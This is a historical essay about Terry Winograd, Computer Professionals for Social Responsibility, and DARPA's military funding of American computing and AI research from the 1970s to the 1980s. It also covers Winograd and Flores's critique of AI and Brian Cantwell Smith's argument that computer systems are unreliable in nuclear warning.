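# Terry Winograd and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility on military funding of computing research

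## Winograd, CPSR and the Pentagon's place in computer science

Terry Winograd (born 1946) is an American computer scientist who became known for his work in artificial intelligence around 1970 and spent most of his career at Stanford University. In the 1980s he argued that computer science in the United States had come to depend on the Defense Department, and he asked what researchers owed the public when they took its money. He was also a founding member of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which grew out of computer scientists' worries about nuclear war. Much of the military funding at issue came from the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), long the main funder of American AI research. Its director in the mid-1970s, George Heilmeier (2007), recalled that it went by DARPA or ARPA depending on the audience, so "ARPA" in older documents refers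 to the same agency.

Winograd's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a mathematics degree from Colorado College, followed by linguistics study in London and a 1970 doctorate in applied mathematics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He wrote the program SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1970, according to the Online Archive of California's *Winograd (Terry Allen) Papers, 1963-2006*. SHRDLU conversed in English about a small world of toy blocks. When a user told it to put a certain block into a box, it worked out which block the user meant and moved a simulated arm. If it could not tell, it answered "I do not know which block you mean." Winograd believed that grammar, meaning and inference had to work together, and that the best way to study them was to build a program that really understood language within a narrow domain, according to the summary *Winograd's SHRDLU*. IT History Society's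 *Terry Allen Winograd* treats SHRDLU as a classic example of how brittle such hand-built programs are, a weakness that later mattered a good deal to Winograd.

The laboratory had a military sponsor, though toy blocks have no obvious military use. In December 1970 its heads, Minsky and Papert, described the laboratory as a research programme that DARPA sponsored through an Office of Naval Research contract, in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (Minsky and Papert, 1970). The following October they asked the agency for another year of funding in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972* (Minsky and Papert, 1971).

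Winograd moved to Stanford in 1973, where he joined another DARPA-funded AI laboratory. From 1972 to 1983 he also consulted for Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a nearby corporate laboratory. Finn and DuPont (2020) point out in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, their history of CPSR's first decade, that PARC had a reputation as a place to do computing research without pressure to apply for DARPA money. Winograd later compared the MIT and Stanford approaches to AI, and described his part in getting money from DARPA's computing office, in an interview with the historian Arthur Norberg (Winograd 1991, *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd*).

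### How DARPA paid for AI

That office was the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), which the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider ran in the early 1960s and again in the mid-1970s. IPTO's managers picked people and laboratories they trusted and gave them large grants to pursue a broad direction. They relied much more on their own judgement than did managers at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder, where outside specialists judge proposals.

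People who did well under this system remember it fondly. In a memoir that Dynamicland (2014) hosts, a former member of the DARPA research community credits the community's success to having "visions rather than goals" and to funding people. He recalls chairing a committee as a new postdoctoral researcher, theoretically guiding Marvin Minsky and other far more senior figures. Twenty years on, Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems (programs that encode a specialist's knowledge), vaguely recalled hardly seeing IPTO's managers. But he also recalled that he would not submit a proposal until they had looked at it and criticised it, so they exercised what control they had early and informally.

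The programme was also very concentrated. In October 1975 Dave Russell of IPTO outlined DARPA's whole basic AI effort in a document preserved in SAILDART (1975), an archive of the Stanford laboratory's old computer files. He listed work at four universities under three headings: expert problem solving at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Feigenbaum's group at Stanford; natural language at MIT, Stanford and Yale; and formal reasoning at Stanford and MIT. Russell counted vision and automatic programming under other programmes. With so few recipients and so few decision-makers, a change of mind at the top of the agency could reach every major AI group in the country within months.

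### The Stanford proposal of 1975

Heilmeier became director of DARPA in late 1974. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* treats his tenure as the first prominent period in which the agency interpreted "useful to the military services" narrowly. The Stanford AI Laboratory, under John McCarthy, was then renewing its funding, and its proposal included Winograd's language research.

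The first signs were mild. In a February letter, also in SAILDART (1975), McCarthy thanked Licklider for detailed comments on a draft and promised a new introduction that almost any non-scientist could follow, with the technical material in appendices. Licklider had asked whether all mention of chess could be removed. McCarthy answered with a remark he credited to the Russian researcher A. S. Kronrod: chess is the fruit fly of AI, and although elephants are more useful than fruit flies, nobody can keep a thousand elephants in a bottle to study their genetics. McCarthy did not treat any of this as an intrusion, and he reported that one of his group leaders said the comments had "restored his faith in the government".

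On 2 April Licklider (1975) sent the heads of the leading AI laboratories a long "Easter" message. He wrote that DARPA had spent more than $50 million on basic AI research over more than ten years, and that defence officials who asked about the payoff really meant "where are the intelligent weapon systems?" Licklider took it as an axiom that computers able to understand natural language, Winograd's subject, would have profound consequences for the military. Heilmeier wanted to know who in the Defense Department needed a given piece of work and would pay for it now. His list of useful things for IPTO to do included reading Morse code through noise and helping with sonar.

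Licklider had firmer news by the time he finished writing, three days after he began. Heilmeier wanted most AI research redirected towards testing what the field could do for real defence needs. He also wanted NSF or some other agency to take over the basic research, or at least a larger share of it. The AI budget would stay the same for the moment, but it now had to cover applications too. Licklider said he disliked the change, but he conceded that IPTO had always been weak at connecting its research with the department that paid for it. He assured the laboratories that he did not mean to push them into research they did not want to do.

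On 25 August McCarthy received a first reaction to the revised proposal. This message contains the only line about Winograd in the correspondence. SAILDART (1975) preserves it without its sender's name, but Licklider, who copied himself on other messages, probably wrote it. The sender told McCarthy that the total was well over what DARPA had available, and that "Terry's section" seemed no more definite, although the agency had asked for it to be. He also warned that headquarters would not spend so much on formal reasoning, because understanding mathematical proofs had little bearing on "tangible Defense problems", but he thought the "reorientation of the vision part" looked very helpful.

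The writer objected to formal reasoning on military grounds, but complained only that Winograd's section was vague, as a civilian reviewer might have done. Winograd also kept his funding. In October Les Earnest, who handled much of the laboratory's business with DARPA, told the group leaders to expect about the same level of support for the next 18 months. When Russell asked for a jargon-free list of recent accomplishments, Winograd told Earnest that he had nothing significant to report, since his group had spent its effort on the foundations of a new system and on writing proposals. DARPA was still funding his work two years later. *Recent Research in Computer Science* (McCarthy, Binford and colleagues, 1977), a report to the agency, lists Winograd as an associate investigator and describes his group's work on KRL, a language for representing knowledge, without giving it any military purpose.

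The vision research is the better evidence of pressure. In October 1975 Earnest read a draft summary of the laboratory's robotics work and noticed that it strongly emphasized applications to remotely piloted vehicles. He was not convinced that the connection was close enough to mention. By 1977 the stated objective of the laboratory's image research was to locate and monitor buildings, airfields, aircraft and vehicles in aerial pictures, and McCarthy and colleagues offered one of its methods as a promising way to guide a vehicle to a target. Together, the documents suggest that DARPA's demands changed some projects a lot and others mainly in their paperwork. The paperwork was itself a burden. Russell wanted milestones for each project as far ahead as fiscal year 1980, and Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* quotes Earnest as saying in 1999 that "there's no way to schedule discoveries."

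### Strategic Computing

Eight years after the Easter message, DARPA tied AI to military uses on a much larger scale. It published the plan for its new programme, *Strategic Computing*, on 28 October 1983. The programme aimed to develop a broad line of "machine intelligence technology" and demonstrate it on critical defence problems. The term meant computers that could see, understand speech and ordinary language, and reason with an expert's knowledge. DARPA also expected the programme to benefit American industry.

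DARPA's planners made the military case by arguing that the armed forces needed machines that could adapt to what their designers had not foreseen. They told the story of a radar that was supposed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre. The enemy, who had the same radar, sent in aircraft in groups of four that split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the midpoint of each group until it had lost all four. Engineers had to recreate the situation at home, write and test new software and fly it out to the field, which took several days even as a crash effort. CPSR's members would draw nearly the opposite lesson from failures of this kind. The planners also imagined fully autonomous land, sea and air vehicles for reconnaissance and attack missions.

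DARPA chose three applications to begin with:

- an autonomous vehicle, able to operate without a driver
- a "pilot's associate", an intelligent assistant for aircrew
- a battle management system for an aircraft carrier and the ships around it

These were supposed to "pull" the research along. Each would demand abilities such as vision or speech recognition at a certain level by a certain date, and the researchers would then have to supply them. DARPA estimated the cost of the first five years at about $600 million, but it set yearly figures only for the first three (in millions of dollars):

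| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military applications | 6 | 15 | 27 |
| Technology base | 26 | 50 | 83 |
| Infrastructure | 16 | 27 | 36 |
| Programme support | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 95 | 150 |

The applications thus took about 16% of the early money, and more than half went to the general technology they relied on. But DARPA expected spending on applications to rise rapidly in the late 1980s. The program cost about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Finn and DuPont take that figure from *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned.

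Industry would build the military systems using university research. DARPA planned to hold competitions for most of the hardware and software work. For the most advanced AI ideas, where it wanted heavy university involvement, it would consult leading people in the field and then make a "directed selection", which sounds a lot like how IPTO used to work.

DARPA described Strategic Computing as a programme in which the military applications drove everything else. Finn and DuPont give a more cynical account, in which DARPA's managers included the applications to satisfy generals and justify the programme to Congress. If they are right, a university researcher funded by the programme might have been doing much the same work as before under a new label, whereas on DARPA's description that work was an early step in developing a weapon. The budget is consistent with both accounts, at least for the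 first three years.

Strategic Computing is easy to confuse with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", President Reagan's programme to defend against nuclear missiles, announced in March 1983. SDI had its own office outside DARPA and cost far more, about $22 billion over eight years according to Finn and DuPont.

### From a mailing list to CPSR

CPSR is older than both programmes and grew out of concern about nuclear war, not research funding. In 1981 Severo Ornstein, a computer scientist at PARC who had begun his career on the military's SAGE air defence system, and colleagues there set up an internal mailing list for people who shared that concern. The group soon began meeting regularly with Stanford researchers and graduate students, others from the industry and local activists. Finn and DuPont quote Winograd's 1982 description of the group as discussing what computer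 professionals could do for "the movement for nuclear disarmament".

The members chose a name in the summer of 1982. Early in 1983 they registered CPSR as a non-profit organisation, opened an office in Palo Alto and began a newsletter. Ornstein was a co-founder, Brian Cantwell Smith became the first president, and Lucy Suchman, another founding member, co-directed the Palo Alto chapter with John Larson. Winograd was also a founding member, according to the biographical note to a Stanford oral history, Winograd (2023), *Terry Winograd*. He joined the national board in 1984 and was president from 1987 to 1990.

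The founders modelled CPSR on Physicians for Social Responsibility. Doctors had shown that a profession could oppose nuclear war by speaking about what it knew, and CPSR copied that approach and the system of local chapters. CPSR's guidelines made education its main work and ruled out lobbying for specific legislation. Early on, in discussions that Suchman often led, members disagreed about whether to object to military computing because it was wrong or because it would not work. Smith strongly favoured the technical argument, and CPSR's early public statements mostly followed him, warning for instance that a computer failure or a human error could set off a nuclear war by accident.

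Strategic Computing put the members in a more awkward position than the issue of nuclear war had, because their own field depended on DARPA's money and the programme had broad support among computer scientists, including some at PARC. Finn and DuPont describe CPSR's opposition to military funding of AI as uneasy. PARC's management did not support the activism but did not threaten anyone over it. The risks were greater elsewhere. One major computing conference refused CPSR a booth, and some members lost opportunities in a field where so much of the research money was military.

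## How military funding shapes university research

Winograd wrote two essays about computing's dependence on the Pentagon. "Some Thoughts on Military Funding" opened the spring 1984 issue of the CPSR newsletter, a few months after DARPA published its plan for Strategic Computing. Stanford issued "Strategic Computing Research and the Universities" as a departmental report in 1987, and Winograd's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 1989 version in a collection edited by Schuler and Jacky. Finn and DuPont cite his 1984 writing only in passing, to support their point about PARC as a refuge from DARPA money and to show that the prospect of AI in weapons raised difficult questions for CPSR members with anti-war roots. Their use of it at least suggests that Winograd thought the pressure to apply for DARPA money was real.

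Winograd discussed funding again in a February 2000 conversation, published in full as *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002). He said a scientific topic is good to work on only when it has funding, poses an interesting problem, and comes at a moment in history when researchers can make progress on it. He also said CPSR's work touched on AI only where military funding and military applications depended on practical uses of AI.

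Clark Thompson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published the detailed case from those years in the magazine *Computers and People* in 1986. Thompson covered many of the topics that Winograd's titles suggest, but Thompson's arguments are not evidence of Winograd's views on, say, secrecy or the training of students.

### Which problems get chosen

Winograd told Vendelø that the MIT and Stanford AI laboratories were both funded through "large umbrella programs". Individual projects had a lot of latitude, and nobody had to justify the research project by project. His recollection does not support the simple claim that the Pentagon told researchers what to study. It also fits what happened in 1975, when his own language group kept its funding even though DARPA found its plans vague.

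Thompson remembered the same arrangement. A single Pentagon grant, he wrote, could once support everything from AI to hardware, software and theory. By 1986 he thought those days were over. Strategic Computing tied AI to hardware and left traditional software "in the lurch", while SDI might pay for software and a little theory. NSF was supposed to fill the gaps, but most of Berkeley's theorists had just taken a 15% cut in their NSF grant. Thompson concluded that even theorists now had to apply to the Pentagon. (He presumed that the same thing had happened at other universities, without giving evidence for it.)

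On this account, military funding shapes research without anyone giving orders, because researchers follow the money to the topics it supports. Thompson was less concerned about individuals having to modify their research somewhat than about the whole field having to do so at once, under a funder whose priorities changed with its missions and whose budgets rose and fell sharply. He also doubted that the Pentagon could be a reliable funder of basic science, because the 1969 Mansfield amendment required Pentagon-funded research to have a direct relationship to a military function.

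The amendment gave researchers and officials a reason to describe the same work in different ways. In *Department of Defense R&D in the University*, Glantz and Albers (1974) compared Stanford's description of each of its 111 Defense Department contracts and grants with the one on file at the Pentagon's documentation centre. They objected on principle to outside, non-scientific standards heavily influencing which projects a university undertakes. They thought such standards might be proper for industry or government, but that universities exist partly to protect the scientific process from them.

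Thompson's main example of a distorted choice was computer networking. DARPA had built the ARPANET, an experimental network linking research sites, but for five years most federal networking money had gone into using its ideas to build a military network called MILNET. Thompson predicted that private industry would be left to build a national network and would produce a "tower of Babel" of machines that could not communicate with each other. He thought that to prevent this, NSF or the National Bureau of Standards would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars hiring the necessary talent.

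DARPA's research did have a very large civilian benefit, which Thompson had said was unlikely. NSF began running a national backbone, NSFNET, later the same year, and Finn and DuPont describe how the ARPANET gave way to it and then to the commercial Internet. But NSF, a civilian agency, had to pay for the civilian network, which was more or less what Thompson was asking for.

### Students and staff

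Computer scientists were scarce in the mid-1980s. Thompson pointed to hundreds of unfilled academic posts and to an executive at the computer maker DEC who believed that a lack of people, not money, was holding back industrial research. DARPA forecast in a brochure that the number of graduate students on its research projects would double in each of the next two fiscal years. Thompson thought too many of the field's experts already spent their time on radar software and on Ada, a programming language that the Pentagon had commissioned.

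DARPA had anticipated a version of this problem. Newman (1984), in a post to an online discussion group, quoted a passage from the Strategic Computing plan about avoiding a "dangerous depletion" of university computer science. The planners worried that a large programme could draw too many people away from the departments it relied on, while Thompson's concern was what the people who stayed would work on.

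Thompson's evidence is weaker here than elsewhere. The brochure counted students on DARPA projects, but a student whom DARPA pays to study computer vision can later use that skill in a civilian job. If DARPA's money increased the total number of graduate students, it would have eased the shortage. Thompson did not track students' careers, so he could not show that the funding trained them specifically for military work. He proposed no remedy specific to students, but he wanted civilian agencies to offer projects large enough to compete for them.

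### The right to publish

The conflict over publication was much more open. The Reagan administration worried that unclassified but militarily useful research was reaching the Soviet bloc. A former White House science official, cited in a Communications of the ACM column on scientific communication and national security, said that some 44 groups in at least ten departments were studying the subject or carrying out policy on it.

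In 1984 the Pentagon proposed that researchers it funded submit reports of their results at least 90 days before publication, so that it could restrict public access to reports containing material it judged sensitive. Stanford, Caltech and MIT told the Pentagon that they would stop accepting its research money if it insisted on this, and Harvard joined them by June, as Communications of the ACM's *General News and Notes* (1984) reported. Stanford and MIT were among DARPA's most important AI grantees, so both the universities and the Pentagon had a lot to lose.

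Thompson wrote in 1986 that the department kept "tightening the screws" after the threat. As far as he knew, it first enforced review clauses in Strategic Computing, where researchers had to submit papers 30, 60 or even 90 days in advance. In August 1985 the director of SDI, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, went further, announcing that university researchers on his programme could publish only after SDI officials had checked whether the subject matter was sensitive.

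In 1981 DARPA asked academic chip designers to keep non-citizens away from their research equipment. Caltech agreed, but the faculty at Berkeley, Stanford and MIT refused. The Pentagon also reserved the right to withdraw papers from conferences, to make people sign non-disclosure agreements before attending, and on rare occasions to cancel a conference. The presidents of twelve technical societies wrote to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and won some reassurances. Thompson found it humiliating that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for academic computer scientists, had not signed the letter.

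A full professor refused to send a student's dissertation to Thompson's co-author in Czechoslovakia because he did not want to risk offending his military sponsor. The dissertation was officially marked "distribution unlimited", so no rule stopped him from sending it. Refusing a review clause would not have helped, since he was guessing at what his sponsor might dislike.

Overall, Thompson judged that researchers were "collectively holding the DoD at bay", but he doubted that they could continue to do so as they came to depend more on the department's money.

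### Dependence in numbers

According to Thompson, NSF funded 69% of basic research in academic computer science in 1976 and about 31% in 1985, when its share was significantly smaller than the Defense Department's. His percentages appear to cover only federal money, because he dealt with other sources separately. He estimated that industry, states, universities and others provided $25 million in 1985, but acknowledged in *Military direction of academic CS research*, his version of the argument for *Communications of the ACM*, that exact data were unavailable. The Pentagon's lead was larger when he included applied research. He concluded that military agencies now directed most academic computer science research.

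NSF's share fell from 69% to 31%, but its spending would have fallen in dollar terms only if the total had grown less than about 2.2 times. The total seems to have grown much more than that. The Scientist's *Does DOD Funding Skew Computer Science Research?* reported on an ACM group's study, which found that computer science funding from the four main federal agencies had risen nearly tenfold since 1976, from a little over $50 million. That count is broader than Thompson's, but it makes it likely that NSF's spending had grown and the Pentagon's had grown faster, though the Berkeley theorists could still lose out.

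The other problem is the word "directed", because Thompson's figures show only who paid. Winograd's memory of umbrella grants shows that a funder can pay for most of a laboratory and direct rather little of its work. The figures therefore support the conclusion only when combined with the separate evidence about review clauses and narrower programmes.

Thompson's estimate for the whole country is shakier. The Defense Department spent $10.5 billion on electronics and computer research and development in 1985, while the information technology industry had spent $10.8 billion in 1983. Thompson assumed that industry's spending grew by 20% a year, which would put it at about $15.6 billion in 1985 and the Pentagon's share of the total at 40%. He then said it was safe to conclude that "well over half" of American computer research had military goals, because industry aimed a significant fraction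 of its own research at the military market. He gave no figure for that fraction, which would have to be about a sixth for the military share to reach even half. The Pentagon's total also includes research on electronics in general.

There is little doubt that the military's share of federal research funding was growing. Thompson noted that defence had taken half of federal research and development money in 1976 and would take almost three-quarters under the proposed 1986 budget. Military research was due to grow by $8 billion in one year, more than five times NSF's entire budget. The National Academies, using spending data up to 1991, found that the Defense Department was the largest supporter of academic computer science and engineering, with most of that support coming from DARPA.

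This was partly a matter of policy, though most academics, in Thompson's experience, regarded it as a slightly unfortunate accident of history. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* quotes a 1980 speech in which a Pentagon research official said that relations with universities had weakened in the mid-1960s and early 1970s and that the department was working to repair them.

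In its budget request for fiscal year 2005, however, NSF said it provided 52% of federal support for basic computer science research at academic institutions, so the Defense Department's share was at most 48%. This is close to Thompson's measure of basic research, but the figure is more than twenty years old, so it is a poor guide to the split in 2026.

NSF's recovery coincided with cuts in DARPA's funding for universities. According to Wetmachine's *where are they now?*, a blog post and therefore a weak source, DARPA's computer science funding for universities fell from $214 million to $123 million in the years after the attacks of September 2001. Its total computer science budget rose from $546 million to $583 million over the same period, so the universities' share fell from 39% to 21%. IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Defense Dollars for Computer Science Plunge* describes how David Patterson, a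 Berkeley professor and president of the ACM, proposed using machine learning to make distributed computer systems more robust. DARPA took months to send a perfunctory rejection, and NSF also turned him down.

Probably the best evidence that the field depended on military money is that when the Pentagon reduced its support, researchers who had complained that it paid for too much found no civilian agency ready to take over. Thompson had wanted to build up civilian funding first. He wanted computer scientists to push the National Science Board, which governs NSF, to lobby Congress for civilian projects worth billions of dollars. He argued that NSF's peer review would give the field a much more stable base if Congress funded the agency properly.

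Some people declined military funding. Thurston (1987), in *Military funding in mathematics*, described looking for funds for computing at Princeton so that he could spend less time on maintenance and programming. People repeatedly offered him opportunities for military funding, and he turned them down. More than one person criticised him on ethical grounds for refusing.

### Lending support to a programme

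Thompson thought dependence also affected what computer scientists said in public. They were reluctant to criticise Strategic Computing or SDI because doing so would damage their own field, at least in the short run. He thought these programmes would almost certainly fail to deliver what the Pentagon had promised Congress. But they would produce some knowledge, some military benefit and a good deal of research funding, so a computer scientist could rationally support any of them. Congress would then hear support for a programme from experts, many of whom did not believe in its stated goals.

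David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an SDI advisory panel in 1985, described something similar. Finn and DuPont quote his account of the early meetings, where he could see "the dollar figures dazzling everyone". He recalled that several speakers were visibly delighted by the endless technical challenges of pursuing goals he considered unattainable.

The evidence that funding decided who spoke up is mixed. The three CPSR leaders who published a critique of Strategic Computing in 1984 worked at PARC, which Xerox funded. This fits Thompson's argument. But Winograd criticised military funding from Stanford, which received a lot of it, and some researchers at PARC supported the programme. Thompson again proposed a political remedy, in which computer scientists would act as citizens and press the Pentagon to stop spending tax money on "grandiose and impossible" initiatives.

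### What the money bought

Mark Stefik, one of the supporters at PARC, assessed the programme for the ACM's members in *Strategic Computing at DARPA* (1985). He wrote that DARPA had always spent most of its budget on ordnance and aerospace technology, with about 10% going to computer science. That share had still been critical for computer scientists and had supported many influential projects at major universities and laboratories. Finn and DuPont add that supporters saw a chance to change computer science research for generations, which is what CPSR feared.

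The two sides therefore agreed about how much influence DARPA had but disagreed about whether that influence was benign. Stefik's proportions can support either view. If computer science was only a tenth of DARPA's budget, the agency could be patient and let good people follow their interests. But it could also cut or redirect that tenth with little effect on itself and enormous effects on the field.

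A good deal of testimony, including Winograd's, supports the benign view. Good Science Project describes how DARPA's computing office in the 1960s interpreted military usefulness very broadly, on the principle that "what's good for the nation will be good for DARPA." Researchers got long-term funding with few conditions, and their work eventually gave the public the Internet. A defender of this funding could fairly add that NSF's peer review has its own biases and might never have risked so much money on a few laboratories.

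This freedom depended on who was running the agency. DARPA narrowed what it counted as useful in the mid-1970s, and Thompson thought it was directing research more closely again in the 1980s. Critics also question how free "basic" research is when a military agency writes the call for proposals. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) studies Pentagon grant calls from 2007 to 2023, concentrating on those addressed to AI researchers, and describes the funding as a form of enlistment. Lucy Suchman also helped found CPSR.

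### How far Strategic Computing steered the universities

The programme did badly by its own standards. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, concludes that it over-promised and under-delivered, and faded into "embarrassed obscurity" in the early 1990s. Thompson had more or less predicted this. The programme may still have affected university research, since a project can occupy hundreds of researchers for years without producing a useful battle management system.

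Roland and Shiman wrote the fullest history. DARPA commissioned it, which might make a reader suspicious, but Roland writes in the preface that the contract was "fraught with difficulty" and ended before the work was complete. The history covers the autonomous vehicle, the pilot's associate and the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of simple processors working in parallel. It continues into the high-performance computing programmes of the early 1990s, which aimed to build much faster computers for science and industry as well as defence.

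These events suggest that the military applications influenced the research less than DARPA's plan had promised, which favours Finn and DuPont's more cynical account of why DARPA's managers included them. So Strategic Computing probably steered universities more towards certain fields, especially AI and the hardware to run it, than towards particular weapons. On this reading, Thompson's complaint about the neglect of traditional software and theory holds up fairly well, but the stronger claim that the programme turned academic computer science into weapons research does not. Even so, a researcher who used this money to work on computer vision was helping DARPA make its case for autonomous vehicles, whether or not the vehicles ever worked.

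## Winograd's critique of AI and the case against AI in weapons

Whether anyone should trust the resulting machines in a war was a separate question from who paid for the research. By the mid-1980s Winograd had rejected the approach to AI that made him famous. He explained why in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), which he wrote with Fernando Flores.

Flores had served in Salvador Allende's government in Chile and spent three years in prison after the coup. The Chilean authorities would release him only if he had a job abroad, so two Stanford professors found him a research post in computer science. Winograd told Vendelø that he first heard of Flores from a Chilean scientist at a meeting, and that he had insisted no such person worked in his department. Flores later gave him a book on the philosophy of science, and their discussions grew into a paper, then a monograph, then the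 book. Winograd said his conversations with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI, also influenced his move away from the field.

### What a program leaves out

The book's argument starts with the decisions a programmer makes before writing a program for some task: what kinds of object the situation contains, what properties they can have and what rules connect them. The program then works only with symbols for those things. SHRDLU could reason about the shapes, colours and positions of its blocks, but not about whether a block might melt, because Winograd had given it no terms for melting.

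Winograd and Flores thought that people understand situations by relying on a background of experience, habits and purposes that they mostly don't notice. Their book borrows an example from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, in which a carpenter busy hammering does not think of the hammer as an object with properties until it slips or breaks. Nobody could write this background down completely, because any description would rely on further background for its meaning.

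In their example from ordinary conversation, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is. Unable to find it, the person learns that it is in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but useless to someone who is thirsty. A programmer could add a rule that "water" means something to drink, but the program would then mislead someone worried about damp. The right meaning depends on why the person asked, and the possible reasons are endless.

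A program can't take account of what its designers left out of their description of a situation, a limit that Winograd and Flores called blindness. When the description doesn't fit, the program keeps applying it, whereas a person can look again and describe the situation in new terms.

Winograd's argument does not depend on the mind being mysterious. He told Vendelø that he believes thinking is a purely mechanical process in the brain, but he rejected the narrower idea that thinking about a dog means activating a computer-like symbol for a dog. His argument shows that a program's description will have gaps, but not how often they will matter. A missile warning centre may not be able to tolerate the few wrong answers that a bank can.

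### CPSR's reliability argument

Winograd's article "DARPA strategic computing proposal" appeared on the front page of the CPSR newsletter in winter 1984. Three other CPSR leaders, Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, made the group's technical case against DARPA's programme in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the same year.

DARPA's planners had offered AI as the cure for failures like that of the radar in their story. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman thought that AI had the same weakness as other software: "like all computer systems, artificial intelligence systems may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations." They considered this a fundamental limit on reliability and concluded that nobody should use such systems for decisions where a mistake could be devastating. Their conclusion allows most uses of computers, including many military ones, because it depends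 on the stakes as well as the software.

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, explained the reason for the limit. He was addressing a congress in Budapest of physicians campaigning against nuclear war, and he criticized program verification, a branch of computer science that tries to prove programs correct. Such a proof involves a specification of what the program should do and the program itself, which states how to do it. The proof shows that any machine that follows the program will satisfy the specification.

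Smith's example was a program that takes a number C and finds numbers A and B such that A × B = C. If C is 14, the programmer expects 2 and 7, but the program may return 1 and 14, which also satisfy the specification. If the programmer adds that neither A nor B may equal 1, the program can still return −1 and −14. Each time, the program provably meets its specification but doesn't do what the programmer wanted. Smith thought computer scientists should call this "relative consistency" and drop the word "correctness."

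Specifications are harder to get right outside mathematics because they describe a model of the world, and a model has to ignore most of the world to be useful. Smith asked his audience to imagine ordering a refrigerator. The contract might set the temperature, power consumption, cost and volume, but it probably wouldn't rule out a refrigerator that flings out projectiles when someone opens the door. Human readers fill such gaps with common sense, which the programs of the time lacked. Logicians had a precise theory of how a program relates to its model, but in Smith's view nobody had a theory of how the model relates to the world.

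He also pointed out that researchers could then prove things only about programs of up to several hundred lines, while SDI would need at least 10 million. A Pentagon advisory panel had concluded that military applications required computers about a billion times more powerful than existing research systems. Verification tools now handle much larger programs, and the fastest computers have improved by roughly that factor. But the point about models still holds, because a faster computer can still work from a description that omits something important. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson later took a similar view. The blogger egdaylight, who connects her work with Smith's, quotes her as writing that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements."

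Smith agreed with Winograd and Flores's book that programs work from partial descriptions. But Winograd and Flores contrasted programs with human understanding, whereas Smith held that human reasoning also relies on partial models. He thought people should be uneasy about a computer able to decide within seconds to annihilate Europe, and also about a person who had to make the same decision as quickly. He therefore suggested using treaty negotiations to slow the weapons down, which would help whether a machine or a person made the decision.

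### The moonrise of 1960

Smith's main example was a false alarm at Thule in Greenland, where the US had just opened a radar station to detect Soviet missiles. On 5 October 1960 the radar picked up the rising moon, and the station reported a large attack on the United States. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning 1987) gives the system's stated certainty as 99.9%.

ADC's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force account, describes how the station watched the horizon with two fan-shaped beams, one above the other. The moon crossed the lower beam and, 20 minutes later, the upper one, and it set off the highest level of alarm at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado. A missile's whole flight from the Soviet Union takes only about 30 minutes, so no missile would have spent 20 of them climbing between the beams.

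This fits the argument well. The designers had a model of what their radar would see, but as Borning points out, nobody thought about the moon when specifying how the system should act. The equipment did what they had built it to do. A proof that the software was correct would only have shown that it matched a specification that also left out the moon. The people who assessed the warning relied partly on information that no radar designer would have thought to include. According to Smith, they rejected the warning partly because international tension was fairly low and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

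But ADC gives a different reason for the staff's decision: the system never predicted where the missiles would land. Both accounts may be true. If the staff relied on the missing predictions, the evidence against the warning came from the equipment itself, and the episode is weaker evidence for the importance of human background knowledge than Smith's version suggests. Designers could also account for the moon, since the engineers soon found a permanent way to keep its echoes out of the computer. The incident shows that designers failed to foresee something, but it doesn't show that they never could have.

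The next false alarms came from vehicles driving near the radar reflectors and from test equipment. Later ones came from satellites and their fragments, a problem that a modification in July 1961 dealt with. A defender of the system could fairly call this normal debugging, and ADC regarded the false-alarm problem as solved. Smith would answer that debugging works only if the system can survive its mistakes. If Thule had controlled missiles directly, there might have been no chance to fix it. His paper ends by predicting that "there will always be another moon-rise."

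Two later false alarms had more ordinary causes. In November 1979 someone used a NORAD computer connected to the live warning system to run a test tape of a simulated attack, and ten fighters took off during the six-minute alert. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes how President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to telephone Carter when he learned that the attack wasn't real.

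In June 1980 a faulty chip began putting random digits where messages gave the number of missiles detected. The system constantly sent test messages in the same format as real warnings, with the number set to zero, and it had no standard check for errors. About 100 bomber crews received orders to start their engines before officers cancelled the alert after a little over three minutes.

Poor procedures and poor engineering explain these two incidents without any theory of human understanding. Borning, who was worried about accidental war, judged that the US had come nowhere near launching its missiles in either case. Officers had time to notice that the displays made no sense, and procedure required confirmation from an independent system. He thought the danger would be much greater in a crisis, when officers would be less ready to blame the computer.

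People can also misread events when software plays little part. Borning retells an incident from the Suez crisis in November 1956, when American commanders received four reports in one night that together suggested Soviet military action. One report was of unidentified jets over Turkey, which turned out to be a flock of swans. The other three were also wrong or had innocent explanations.

### What connects the two arguments

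Winograd's critique has one documented link to the reliability argument. Smith, one of the people behind that argument, was using Winograd's ideas a year before the book came out. He wrote that modelling has the best chance of even partial success in what Winograd called "systematic domains", where the relevant objects and relationships are already clear and regular. He counted warehouse inventories and the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport as fairly systematic, but not negotiations in a conflict.

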